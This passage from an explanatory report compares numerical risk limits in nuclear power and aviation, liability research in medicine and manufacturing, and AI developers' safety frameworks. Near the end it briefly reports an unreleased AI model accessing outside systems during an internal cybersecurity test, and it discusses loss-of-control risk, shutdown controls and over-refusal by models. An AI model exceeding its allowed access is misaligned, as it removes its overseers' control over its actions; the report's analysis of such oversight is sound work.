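Neither goal limits the chance of a meltdown, which may kill nobody if the containment building holds. The NRC uses a separate benchmark for severe core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Its advisers proposed a limit at that level in 1980, together with one on radioactive releases after a meltdown. They doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than that. The benchmark serves much the same purpose as a capability threshold for AI, since engineers can estimate the risk of core damage more easily than the risk of deaths.

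If all 95 American reactors just met the benchmark, the country could expect one case of severe core damage about every 105 years. The benchmark is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million that Stuart Russell reportedly cited for meltdowns. Designers of newer reactors have aimed for 1 in 100,000. The NRC has a guideline of 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material, so Russell's figures make more sense for a release than for a meltdown.

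The British limits apply to one person's yearly risk of death from a hazard. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, normally treats a risk to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year (1 in 1,000 for workers) and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Unlike a single ceiling, this gives operators a reason to keep improving once they are below the upper limit.

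The American goals cover only deaths. Fukushima's radiation killed few people, if any, but the accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. NRC staff had raised the idea of a goal for contaminated land in 1997 and again in 2000, but advised against it because the consequences were hard to predict. After Fukushima, the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead of exploring a new policy on property damage. Similarly, a limit on AI risk expressed in deaths would not cover a cyberattack that bankrupted thousands of businesses without killing anyone.

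The NRC also had trouble making its limits consistent. Its staff spent years trying to define the "large release" that should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals for deaths, and the commissioners let them stop. AI regulators who set both a ceiling on harm and a capability threshold could easily make them inconsistent too, and the inconsistency would be harder to notice with AI.

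### Predicted and actual meltdowns

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the rate of core melting predicted by the Reactor Safety Study with the actual rate. They counted three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

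Three accidents is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain why there were more than the study predicted. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the probability of three or more about 4%. The study covered only American reactors, so including Chernobyl, which used a Soviet design, somewhat overstates its error. But the count also treats the meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima as one accident, which understates the error.

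An error of a factor of four is small compared with the uncertainty in the AI estimates, one of which gives a range for ransomware damage that spans a factor of 200. An earlier review had favoured the insurers' figure of 1 in 400, which was about 12 times too high if it referred to core melts.

The reasons for the error matter more for AI. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk. The Chernobyl operators took actions that no risk assessment of the time covered. If only known risks are counted, the observed rate is 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. Most of the underestimate therefore came from accidents the analysts had not considered.

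Estimates for individual plants can be less stable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely. If recalculation alone can change a plant's relative risk by a factor of six, a regulator should be wary of refusing a licence because an estimate is slightly over a limit. The NRC similarly decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were still too large to use numerical risk objectives as licensing requirements.

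### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known limit in aviation applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", a failure that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the average probability of each such condition should be on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. Less serious failures have looser limits. A "major" failure, which might injure passengers or significantly increase the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

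The figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 1 per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 1 per billion flight hours.

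The aviation limit is less strict than it sounds, because the risk adds up over many flight hours. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year with a total risk of 1 in 10 million per hour has a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,300, three times the NRC's benchmark for core damage in one reactor. Comparing limits therefore requires checking the time period and event each one covers.

| Limit | Level | What it measures |
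|---|---|---|
| US nuclear goal, prompt death | 1 in 2 million per plant-year | Risk to an average person within a mile |
| US nuclear goal, cancer | 1 in 500,000 per plant-year | Risk of fatal cancer to people within ten miles |
| US core damage benchmark | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe damage to the fuel, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | One person's risk of death from the hazard |
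| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million per year | One person's risk of death from the hazard |
| Aviation, catastrophic | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each separate failure condition in one aircraft |

Manufacturers cannot show by testing alone that a failure is this rare, so they rely mainly on analysis of the design. Engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it failed, and classify the result by severity, which determines the permitted probability. For serious failures in complex systems, they build fault trees from the failure rates of components and, where necessary, check the effects with ground, flight or simulator tests.

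The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If an aircraft has two flight computers that each fail independently once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is about 1 in a billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, both would fail together about a thousand times as often as the limit allows. The guidance therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

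Regulators treat complex aircraft software differently because engineers can't test every state it could be in. Manufacturers instead follow a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. The numerical target therefore has the least influence on software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

### The wrong assumption about 737 MAX pilots

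Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The crews faced several alarms at once, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had not reproduced, and the system kept pushing the nose back down after they raised it.

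That classification allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher than the catastrophic limit and exempted the function from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The conclusion would have been wrong even if every component failure rate in the analysis had been correct. If the function activated by mistake once in 100,000 hours, as the limit for major failures allows, and one crew in 100 failed to recover, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the catastrophic limit permits.

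The FAA still does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. If a warning is recognizable and the response doesn't overload the crew, an analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly. But in its 2024 guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to check this assumption with pilots and human-factors specialists, and after the crashes Congress told the agency to emphasize documentation of pilots' response times. Analysts could make the same mistake in a safety case for an AI agent by assuming that a human supervisor will notice when the agent does something dangerous, especially if the supervisor approves hundreds of harmless actions a day.

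After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA already had an estimate that justified grounding the aircraft, so better risk estimates would not have solved this problem.

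### The Space Shuttle

NASA had no outside regulator to satisfy. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

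The managers relied heavily on past success. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, one of them to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman later objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. A failed seal destroyed Challenger on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The 24 earlier successes could have ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

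NASA later used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights. It put the risk of the first at 1 in 12, so even the engineers had been too optimistic. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell significantly only after the two accidents made those causes obvious. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk rose by about 80% after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam insulation, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More foam then struck the Shuttle in flight, and a piece of foam caused the loss of Columbia in 2003.

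### Whether the numbers helped

Supporters of numerical limits can point to what engineers learned by calculating risks. In 1988 the NRC asked every nuclear operator to look for its plant's particular weaknesses and, if necessary, correct them. Most operators used a probabilistic risk assessment, although the NRC did not require one. Such an assessment can be useful even when its totals are wrong. If it underestimates the probability of every accident by a factor of four, it still ranks the accidents in the right order, so the operator knows what to fix first.

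Applying a limit takes more than the right order, however, because an estimate that is off by a factor of four can turn a fail into a pass. Critics add that a precise number can make a guess look like a finding. The meteorite comparison and NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 both reassured people more than the evidence justified.

The Shuttle is a weaker example for the critics than it appears, because the managers' figure did not come from a proper risk assessment. NASA had abandoned such assessments during the Apollo programme, after one put the chance of success below 5% and its administrator feared that the numbers would do irreparable harm. But methodical estimates might not have settled the matter, because early risk assessments of the Shuttle ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000 and managers could still have chosen a reassuring figure.

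It is also hard to show that the limits changed many decisions. In 1985, NRC staff compared a few past decisions with the proposed safety goals and found that the goals would generally have led to the same results. Both industries also had inspections, backup systems and strict design rules, so nobody can attribute their safety records to the numbers alone. The record gives stronger support for requiring AI developers to analyze risks and publish the analysis than for letting a single total risk estimate decide whether they may release a model.

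### Whether AI meets the conditions that made the limits workable

Numerical limits work best for designs that change little for years. Cross and Vesely observe in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed far more often on early flights than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after engineers have fixed its early faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was at first about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Delta rocket, which built on an earlier design, the two risks were about equal. Across the vehicles they studied, the chance of losing one typically halved after about 40 flights.

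A new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so it is more like a new rocket than an established one such as the Delta. Developers gain experience much faster than rocket engineers, because a popular model handles millions of requests a day and its common faults appear quickly. But its rare and dangerous faults may not appear before the next model replaces it.

Fault trees also need data on components. Engineers know how often a certain kind of pump fails because thousands of similar pumps are in use, but a neural network has no parts with separate failure rates. Fault trees are more promising for the systems around the model. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request or an access control lets in someone it shouldn't, and combine these rates, provided the developer looks for shared causes of failure. The developer also has to know which events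 to include, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

Incident reports let engineers correct their estimates and fix faults before they kill someone. AI developers have an advantage because they can log everything a model does on their own servers. But the Shuttle's eroded seals show that collecting reports is not enough unless someone treats near misses as evidence of danger.

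A numerical safety limit is easier to enforce when the organization that wants to go ahead does not also decide what counts as a failure. Feynman noted that the FAA counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA started with a similar standard for the Shuttle's engines but later counted only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft and the NRC can refuse to license a reactor, but no American statute requires an AI developer to obtain a comparable certificate before releasing a model. Without such a requirement, a developer that exceeds a limit can change the definition of failure. The 737 MAX shows that the power to refuse certification is still not enough if the regulator accepts the manufacturer's assumptions.

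The numerical limits in both industries also leave out deliberate attacks. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that its guidance covers. Both industries instead rely on guards, locked doors and background checks to prevent attacks. They therefore offer a precedent for a numerical limit on accidents caused by an AI model that maintains a hospital's network, but not for a limit on the chance that criminals or terrorists use a model to cause a catastrophe.

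## Studies of what liability did in medicine and manufacturing

Economic theory predicts that people who have to pay for the harm they cause will take more care. This prediction is hard to test because places with tough liability rules usually differ from other places in many ways. Researchers therefore look for cases in which the law treated similar people differently. Medicine has good examples because lawsuits are common and hospitals keep records on every patient.

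### Patients who cannot sue

American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over careless treatment by military doctors on a base. Their spouses and children can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals under contract with the military. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to study hospital care among nearly 12 million people the military insured between 2003 and 2013.

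Base hospitals may be cheaper for reasons other than liability, so the researchers also compared costs for soldiers' family members, who can sue in both places. Suppose, with invented figures, that a soldier's stay costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off it, while a family member's costs $9,500 and $10,000. Liability can't explain the family members' $500 gap, so that amount is subtracted from the soldiers' $1,000 gap. The remaining $500, or 5% of the off-base cost, is the estimated effect of being unable to sue. The researchers also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers had to go elsewhere.

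NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the economic research organization that circulated the study, reports that both methods found about 5% less hospital care for patients who could not sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital. So some of the tests that doctors order when patients can sue probably protect the doctor more than the patient, which critics call "defensive medicine".

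The researchers do not consider the evidence on patients' health conclusive. Deaths and readmissions are crude measures, which would miss an injury that healed before the patient went home. The findings may also not carry over to civilian medicine, because soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to be salaried.

### Capping damages and dividing blame

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their tort laws, using a random tenth of the records. They separated reforms that earlier researchers had sometimes grouped together. A cap on damages for pain and suffering reduces what a mistake can cost. Another reform restricts joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect everything from any one party at fault, so that a defendant had to be at least half to blame before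 it could owe the whole amount. Currie and MacLeod argue that this second reform ties each party's liability more closely to its own mistakes, because a doctor can no longer rely on the hospital to pay for them.

| Outcome | Effect of capping damages | Effect of restricting joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | Up 5% | Down 7% |
| Preventable complications | Up 6% | Down 13% |
| Complications that doctors can't prevent | None found | None found |
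| Newborns in poor condition | None found | None found |

A cap on damages increased caesareans, even though people often blame lawsuits for America's high rate of them. Currie and MacLeod's explanation is that doctors earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, but the operation is riskier for a patient who doesn't clearly need it. A doctor with less to fear from a lawsuit is therefore freer to choose it. The difference in how doctors are paid may also help reconcile their findings with those of Frakes and Gruber. A salaried doctor earns nothing extra from a scan, and so has less reason to order one when the threat of a lawsuit goes away.

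The timing of the changes supports their account. A new cap applies only to injuries that happen after it takes effect. If a court strikes a cap down, however, doctors can owe full damages for injuries that happened while it was in force. Doctors who expect such a ruling should therefore become more careful before it comes. They did perform fewer caesareans in the year before a cap was struck down, but there was no such change in the year before a new cap took effect.

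The finding about caps and complications is the less secure one, because it weakened when the researchers left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. States also tended to pass several reforms together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Currie and MacLeod assumed that restricting joint liability made doctors more responsible for their own errors, but could not measure whether it did.

Safrin (2018), in *The C-Section Epidemic*, found in national figures that women were no less likely to have a caesarean in states with caps on damages than in states without. This is good evidence that caps don't lower the rate, but weaker evidence that they have no effect, because the mothers in the two groups of states differ. Currie and MacLeod found a slightly lower caesarean rate among births under a cap until they adjusted for such differences.

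It is odd that doctors respond to liability at all, since insurers pay nearly all the damages and set premiums by specialty and area, not by a doctor's own record. Currie and MacLeod point to the lost time, distress and harm to reputation, which insurance doesn't cover. Every malpractice payment goes into a national database that hospitals can search. If AI companies are similar, a public record of settlements might influence them even when the damages are small compared with their revenue.

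### Whether liability stifles innovation

The objection that liability discourages new products has been influential since at least 1990, when the business scholar Michael Porter cited it in calling for an overhaul of American product liability law. Later evidence only partly supports him.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Liability costs at the sample's average level raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but very high liability costs lowered it. The increase was greater for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design products that would bring fewer lawsuits.

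But the data were a snapshot of large companies in the 1980s, and the causation could run the other way if inventive companies attract more lawsuits. Viscusi later took a gloomier view of this evidence in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*. He wrote that causality remains hard to sort out, that courts seem to treat novel risks more harshly than familiar ones, and that very high liability costs lead companies to withdraw products or never introduce them.

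Liability most clearly harmed innovation when people sued companies that had not made the faulty product. In the late 1980s, patients began having serious problems with jaw implants made by Vitek. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of other implants too, including those whose products were not faulty.

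*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests the cause was the loss of supplies rather than a general loss of confidence in implants. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, probably because implants were a tiny part of its business.

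Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though the estimate doesn't subtract the value of any injuries avoided because fewer implants reached patients.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. The risk is greatest when harms are hard to predict and the businesses that buy from a large supplier are small enough to go bankrupt. Suppose a startup builds a medical adviser on a frontier developer's model, gives dangerous advice and runs out of money. If its patients can sue the developer for the full damages, the developer may refuse to let anyone use the model for medicine, however careful they are.

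However, in an earlier study, from 2017, the same two economists found that states had fewer medical device patents after they reduced doctors' liability. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have a reason to buy safer equipment, so reducing their liability can reduce demand for it.

Galasso and Luo's newest study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024; journal version 2026), examines companies that victims sued over the companies' own products. It followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a large group of lawsuits was under way, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category concerned. Competitors in that category also slowed down, by about half as much. The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device and ended soon after the lawsuits did, and the defendants' patenting did not fall.

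The devices companies introduced during and after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. Injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of reported problems, and companies filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits lasted. These measures are imperfect because Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, and even a dangerous device will have few injury reports if few doctors use it.

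Part of the delay may have served no safety purpose. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the victims can present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. An AI developer might hesitate to fix a fault for the same reason. Shorter proceedings, or a rule against using a fix as evidence, would reduce the problem.

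The evidence therefore supports the concern that very high or unpredictable liability stifles innovation, particularly when it falls on a supplier that can easily leave the market, but not the claim that liability does so in general. An unlimited rule covering everything a general-purpose model does could create similar conditions, while a rule limited to harms the developer can control is less likely to.

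Viscusi reports a finding that supports critics of liability. Rubin and Shepherd compared states from 1981 to 2000 and linked reforms that reduced liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road deaths. But accidental deaths include many falls and drownings that involve neither a doctor nor a faulty product, so other differences between the states may explain part of the result. Currie and MacLeod's measure is much closer to the conduct that the law was meant to change.

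### Moving the danger into companies that cannot pay

A company can try to shift liability for a danger to someone else instead of reducing the danger. For example, a large chemical company could hand its most hazardous process to a small contractor with few assets. If people fall ill, they can win in court and still collect very little.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to spin off hazardous work, and they link those changes to the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They studied dangers that take years to cause disease, so a small company may have closed by the time anyone sues. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, similarly found that where employees worked with hazardous materials, companies did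 less of the production themselves and small firms did more of it. Neither result proves that a particular company was trying to avoid lawsuits, since companies also use contractors to save money.

Strict liability can still reduce harm overall. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the economists Alberini and Austin compared accidental toxic releases across American states as their liability laws changed. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but this effect appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced the choice of law. The effect depended on company size. Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialized in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow.

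Contracting out dangerous work can also backfire. *Liability and organizational choice* points out that a contractor close to insolvency has little reason to be careful, so it may cause more accidents, and the resulting liability can cost more than the arrangement saves. Some companies have expanded instead. Gormley and Matsa, in *Growing out of trouble?*, found that when scientists identified new carcinogens to which workers had been exposed, the companies at risk, especially financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with healthy cash flow. The purchases seem to have served managers who had a personal stake in the company's survival, and share prices fell when companies announced them, but they might leave more money for victims.

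A frontier developer would struggle to move model training into a shell company, because training needs enormous amounts of money and computing power. It could more easily leave the riskiest uses to small deployers. For instance, a startup with $1 million could run an autonomous trading agent while the developer collected a fee for each request.

Joint and several liability, which Aguirre proposes for the most autonomous and capable systems, would make this less attractive because victims could still collect from the developer. But the evidence from childbirth suggests that a startup has less reason to supervise its agent if it expects the developer to pay. Requiring the startup to carry insurance would address both problems, provided an insurer would sell it a policy.

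### Testing the rules in a laboratory

Researchers can rarely see how much a real company spends on avoiding a particular accident, but in a laboratory experiment they can measure this spending and change only the liability rule.

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 192 students in Germany. Each student earned 40 tokens by doing sums. In each round, they had a 5% chance of causing an accident that wiped out another student's money, and could pay one token to reduce the chance to 1%. Students paid for safety more often under strict liability or negligence than under no liability, and the two rules did not differ significantly. But liability made less difference than theory predicts, because many students paid to protect the other person even when they would have owed nothing.

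In some sessions the victim stood to lose 50 tokens, more than the injurer could pay. This did not make injurers less careful, but it was a mild test of how judgment-proof companies would behave. Paying one token to reduce the risk by four percentage points is worthwhile for a selfish player with at least 25 tokens to lose (1 / 0.04), and everyone had at least 35, so theory predicted that care would not fall. The experiment did not test a shortfall like that of the developer in the earlier example, which by the same calculation needed $80 billion in assets to find its safeguard worthwhile and had only $20 billion.

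An earlier experiment, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), did find that negligence worked better than strict liability when the required level of care was set correctly. But in that experiment only the person who caused the accident lost money, and participants chose from many levels of care instead of two. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

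Who receives the money also seems to affect how much people spend on prevention. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports an experiment with 308 participants, half of whom decided how much to spend on preventing an accident. An accident cost the victim 300 points, and the injurer paid 270 points, which went to the victim in one version and to a charity in another. A purely selfish player would spend 45 points on prevention in both versions, but average spending was about 25% higher when the victim received the money.

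In theory, Weil's idea of diverting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund would not affect a developer's precautions, but the experiment suggests that it might. *Law and Norms*, another laboratory study, found that a liability rule made people give more weight to others' losses even when the rule was too weak to deter a selfish person. This effect was stronger under strict liability.

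However, companies may not behave like students. The participants in Angelova and colleagues' study earned an average of 8.65 euros for an hour's work, and each made the decision alone. An executive who must answer to investors for a $40 million safeguard may feel much less guilt about a stranger's loss, or may feel guilty but be overruled.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Liability seems to have worked best where defendants knew about a danger and could reduce it themselves, as with preventable complications and toxic releases. It led them to take wasteful precautions when the burden fell on someone else. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan doesn't pay for it, just as an AI developer loses little when its model refuses a reasonable question. Companies withdrew from dangerous markets that were worth little to them. In some cases liability had no visible benefit. Viscusi notes that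 accident rates in the United States have fallen for about a century with no apparent connection to surges in liability costs.

Given this pattern, liability would probably make AI developers work harder to prevent familiar harms such as fraud and bad advice, but also restrict some useful features and leave small, risky markets. The size of these effects is hard to predict because in medicine and manufacturing it depended heavily on how the defendants earned their money.

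Patients and device users also differ from strangers harmed by an AI model because they can, at least in principle, choose a doctor or product and go elsewhere if they hear of problems. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* comes closer to the strangers' situation than the medical studies do. Its results are encouraging about strict liability, but a chemical spill is usually easier to trace to its source than an AI-assisted attack.

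Lawsuits also depend on people finding out about harm. For about twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration let manufacturers report some device problems to a database that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were publicly available substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. AI developers hold most of the records of what their models do, so a liability rule may achieve little unless another law makes them report incidents.

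Slow lawsuits are a greater problem for AI than for medicine. The average malpractice claim took six years from injury to settlement, but obstetricians perform much the same operations six years later. By the time a court rules on one AI model, the developer may have released a dozen others, and the ruling can have influenced those only if the developer anticipated it.

None of these studies tests whether liability deters an unprecedented catastrophe, and their methods could not. Currie and MacLeod could detect a 5% change in caesareans because millions of women give birth every year. Suppose researchers studied a disaster that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each state each year, and that strict liability halved the chance. Over 13 years in 50 states, they would expect about 0.65 disasters without strict liability and 0.33 with it. They would probably see none in either case, so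 they could not tell whether the rule had worked.

Researchers could measure precautions instead of disasters, for example by checking whether developers spend more on testing or delay risky releases after a new liability law takes effect. This would show whether the law changed conduct, but not whether the extra precautions reduced the chance of a catastrophe, because developers might spend the money on preventing the small, common harms that lead to most lawsuits.

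## What AI companies, laws and surveys say about acceptable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that define when a model's risks would be intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that point. A safety framework describes how a developer looks for catastrophic risks, which safeguards it will use and who decides whether a model goes ahead. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an audit by SaferAI, twelve companies had published one by late 2025. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had not. Many of the twelve describe in some detail the harms they want to prevent, but none gives a maximum probability for any of those harms.

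### The wording of the frameworks

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the same condition applies during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of such harm once safeguards are in place. The company therefore judges for itself what is sufficient. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

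Their judgement became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that one of its models, Astra, had reached a Critical threshold, the first to do so. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Outsiders can test those safeguards, but the framework gives no figure for them to compare the remaining risk with.

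OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It says that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and deploys a model only if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels". The section on accepting risk does not specify those levels, but it does include a sensible rule that OpenAI has followed when in doubt, which is to treat a model as crossing a capability threshold if the company cannot rule this out. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

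Google DeepMind's capability thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", a phrase the company does not define. If a model reaches a threshold, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. DeepMind expressly declines to set criteria for accepting misalignment risk because it considers its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

Anthropic came closer to stating a probability in its May 2025 policy, the version SaferAI audited. The policy required safeguards that made attackers "highly unlikely" to get reliable help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. But "highly unlikely" could mean 5% or 0.01%, and it describes the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, not the chance of a catastrophe.

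Several developers also reserve the right to relax their standards if competitors are less careful. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this if another company reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the conditions on such clauses. Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than the other company and to press for regulation. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and confirm that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google warned that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These clauses are understandable in a competitive industry, but they let the least careful developer partly determine how much risk the others accept.

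### Revisions in 2026

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have paused training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and critics object that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A threshold restrains a developer only if the developer has to stop when it can't meet the conditions, so changing the pausing rule can matter more than changing the threshold.

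OpenAI began rewriting its own rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

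By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outside inspector could test that figure, which makes it more useful than a promise of "appropriate" controls. But it measures a safeguard's performance, so to turn it into a risk limit OpenAI would also have to estimate how often someone would notice the danger in time to give the order, and how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds.

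### The audit's method and scores

SaferAI's auditors scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework that did not mention a practice scored 0% for it, and a firm commitment scored more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the results.

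Here are some of the scores. The last column covers only whether the company has set a risk tolerance, the auditors' term for a risk limit.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Setting a risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Below 10% |
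| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | Not given |

Meta did best on setting limits because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI specifies an amount of harm (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, but not for loss of control. Hardly any company mentions taking outside advice on how much risk to accept. None sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to trick the model into helping them.

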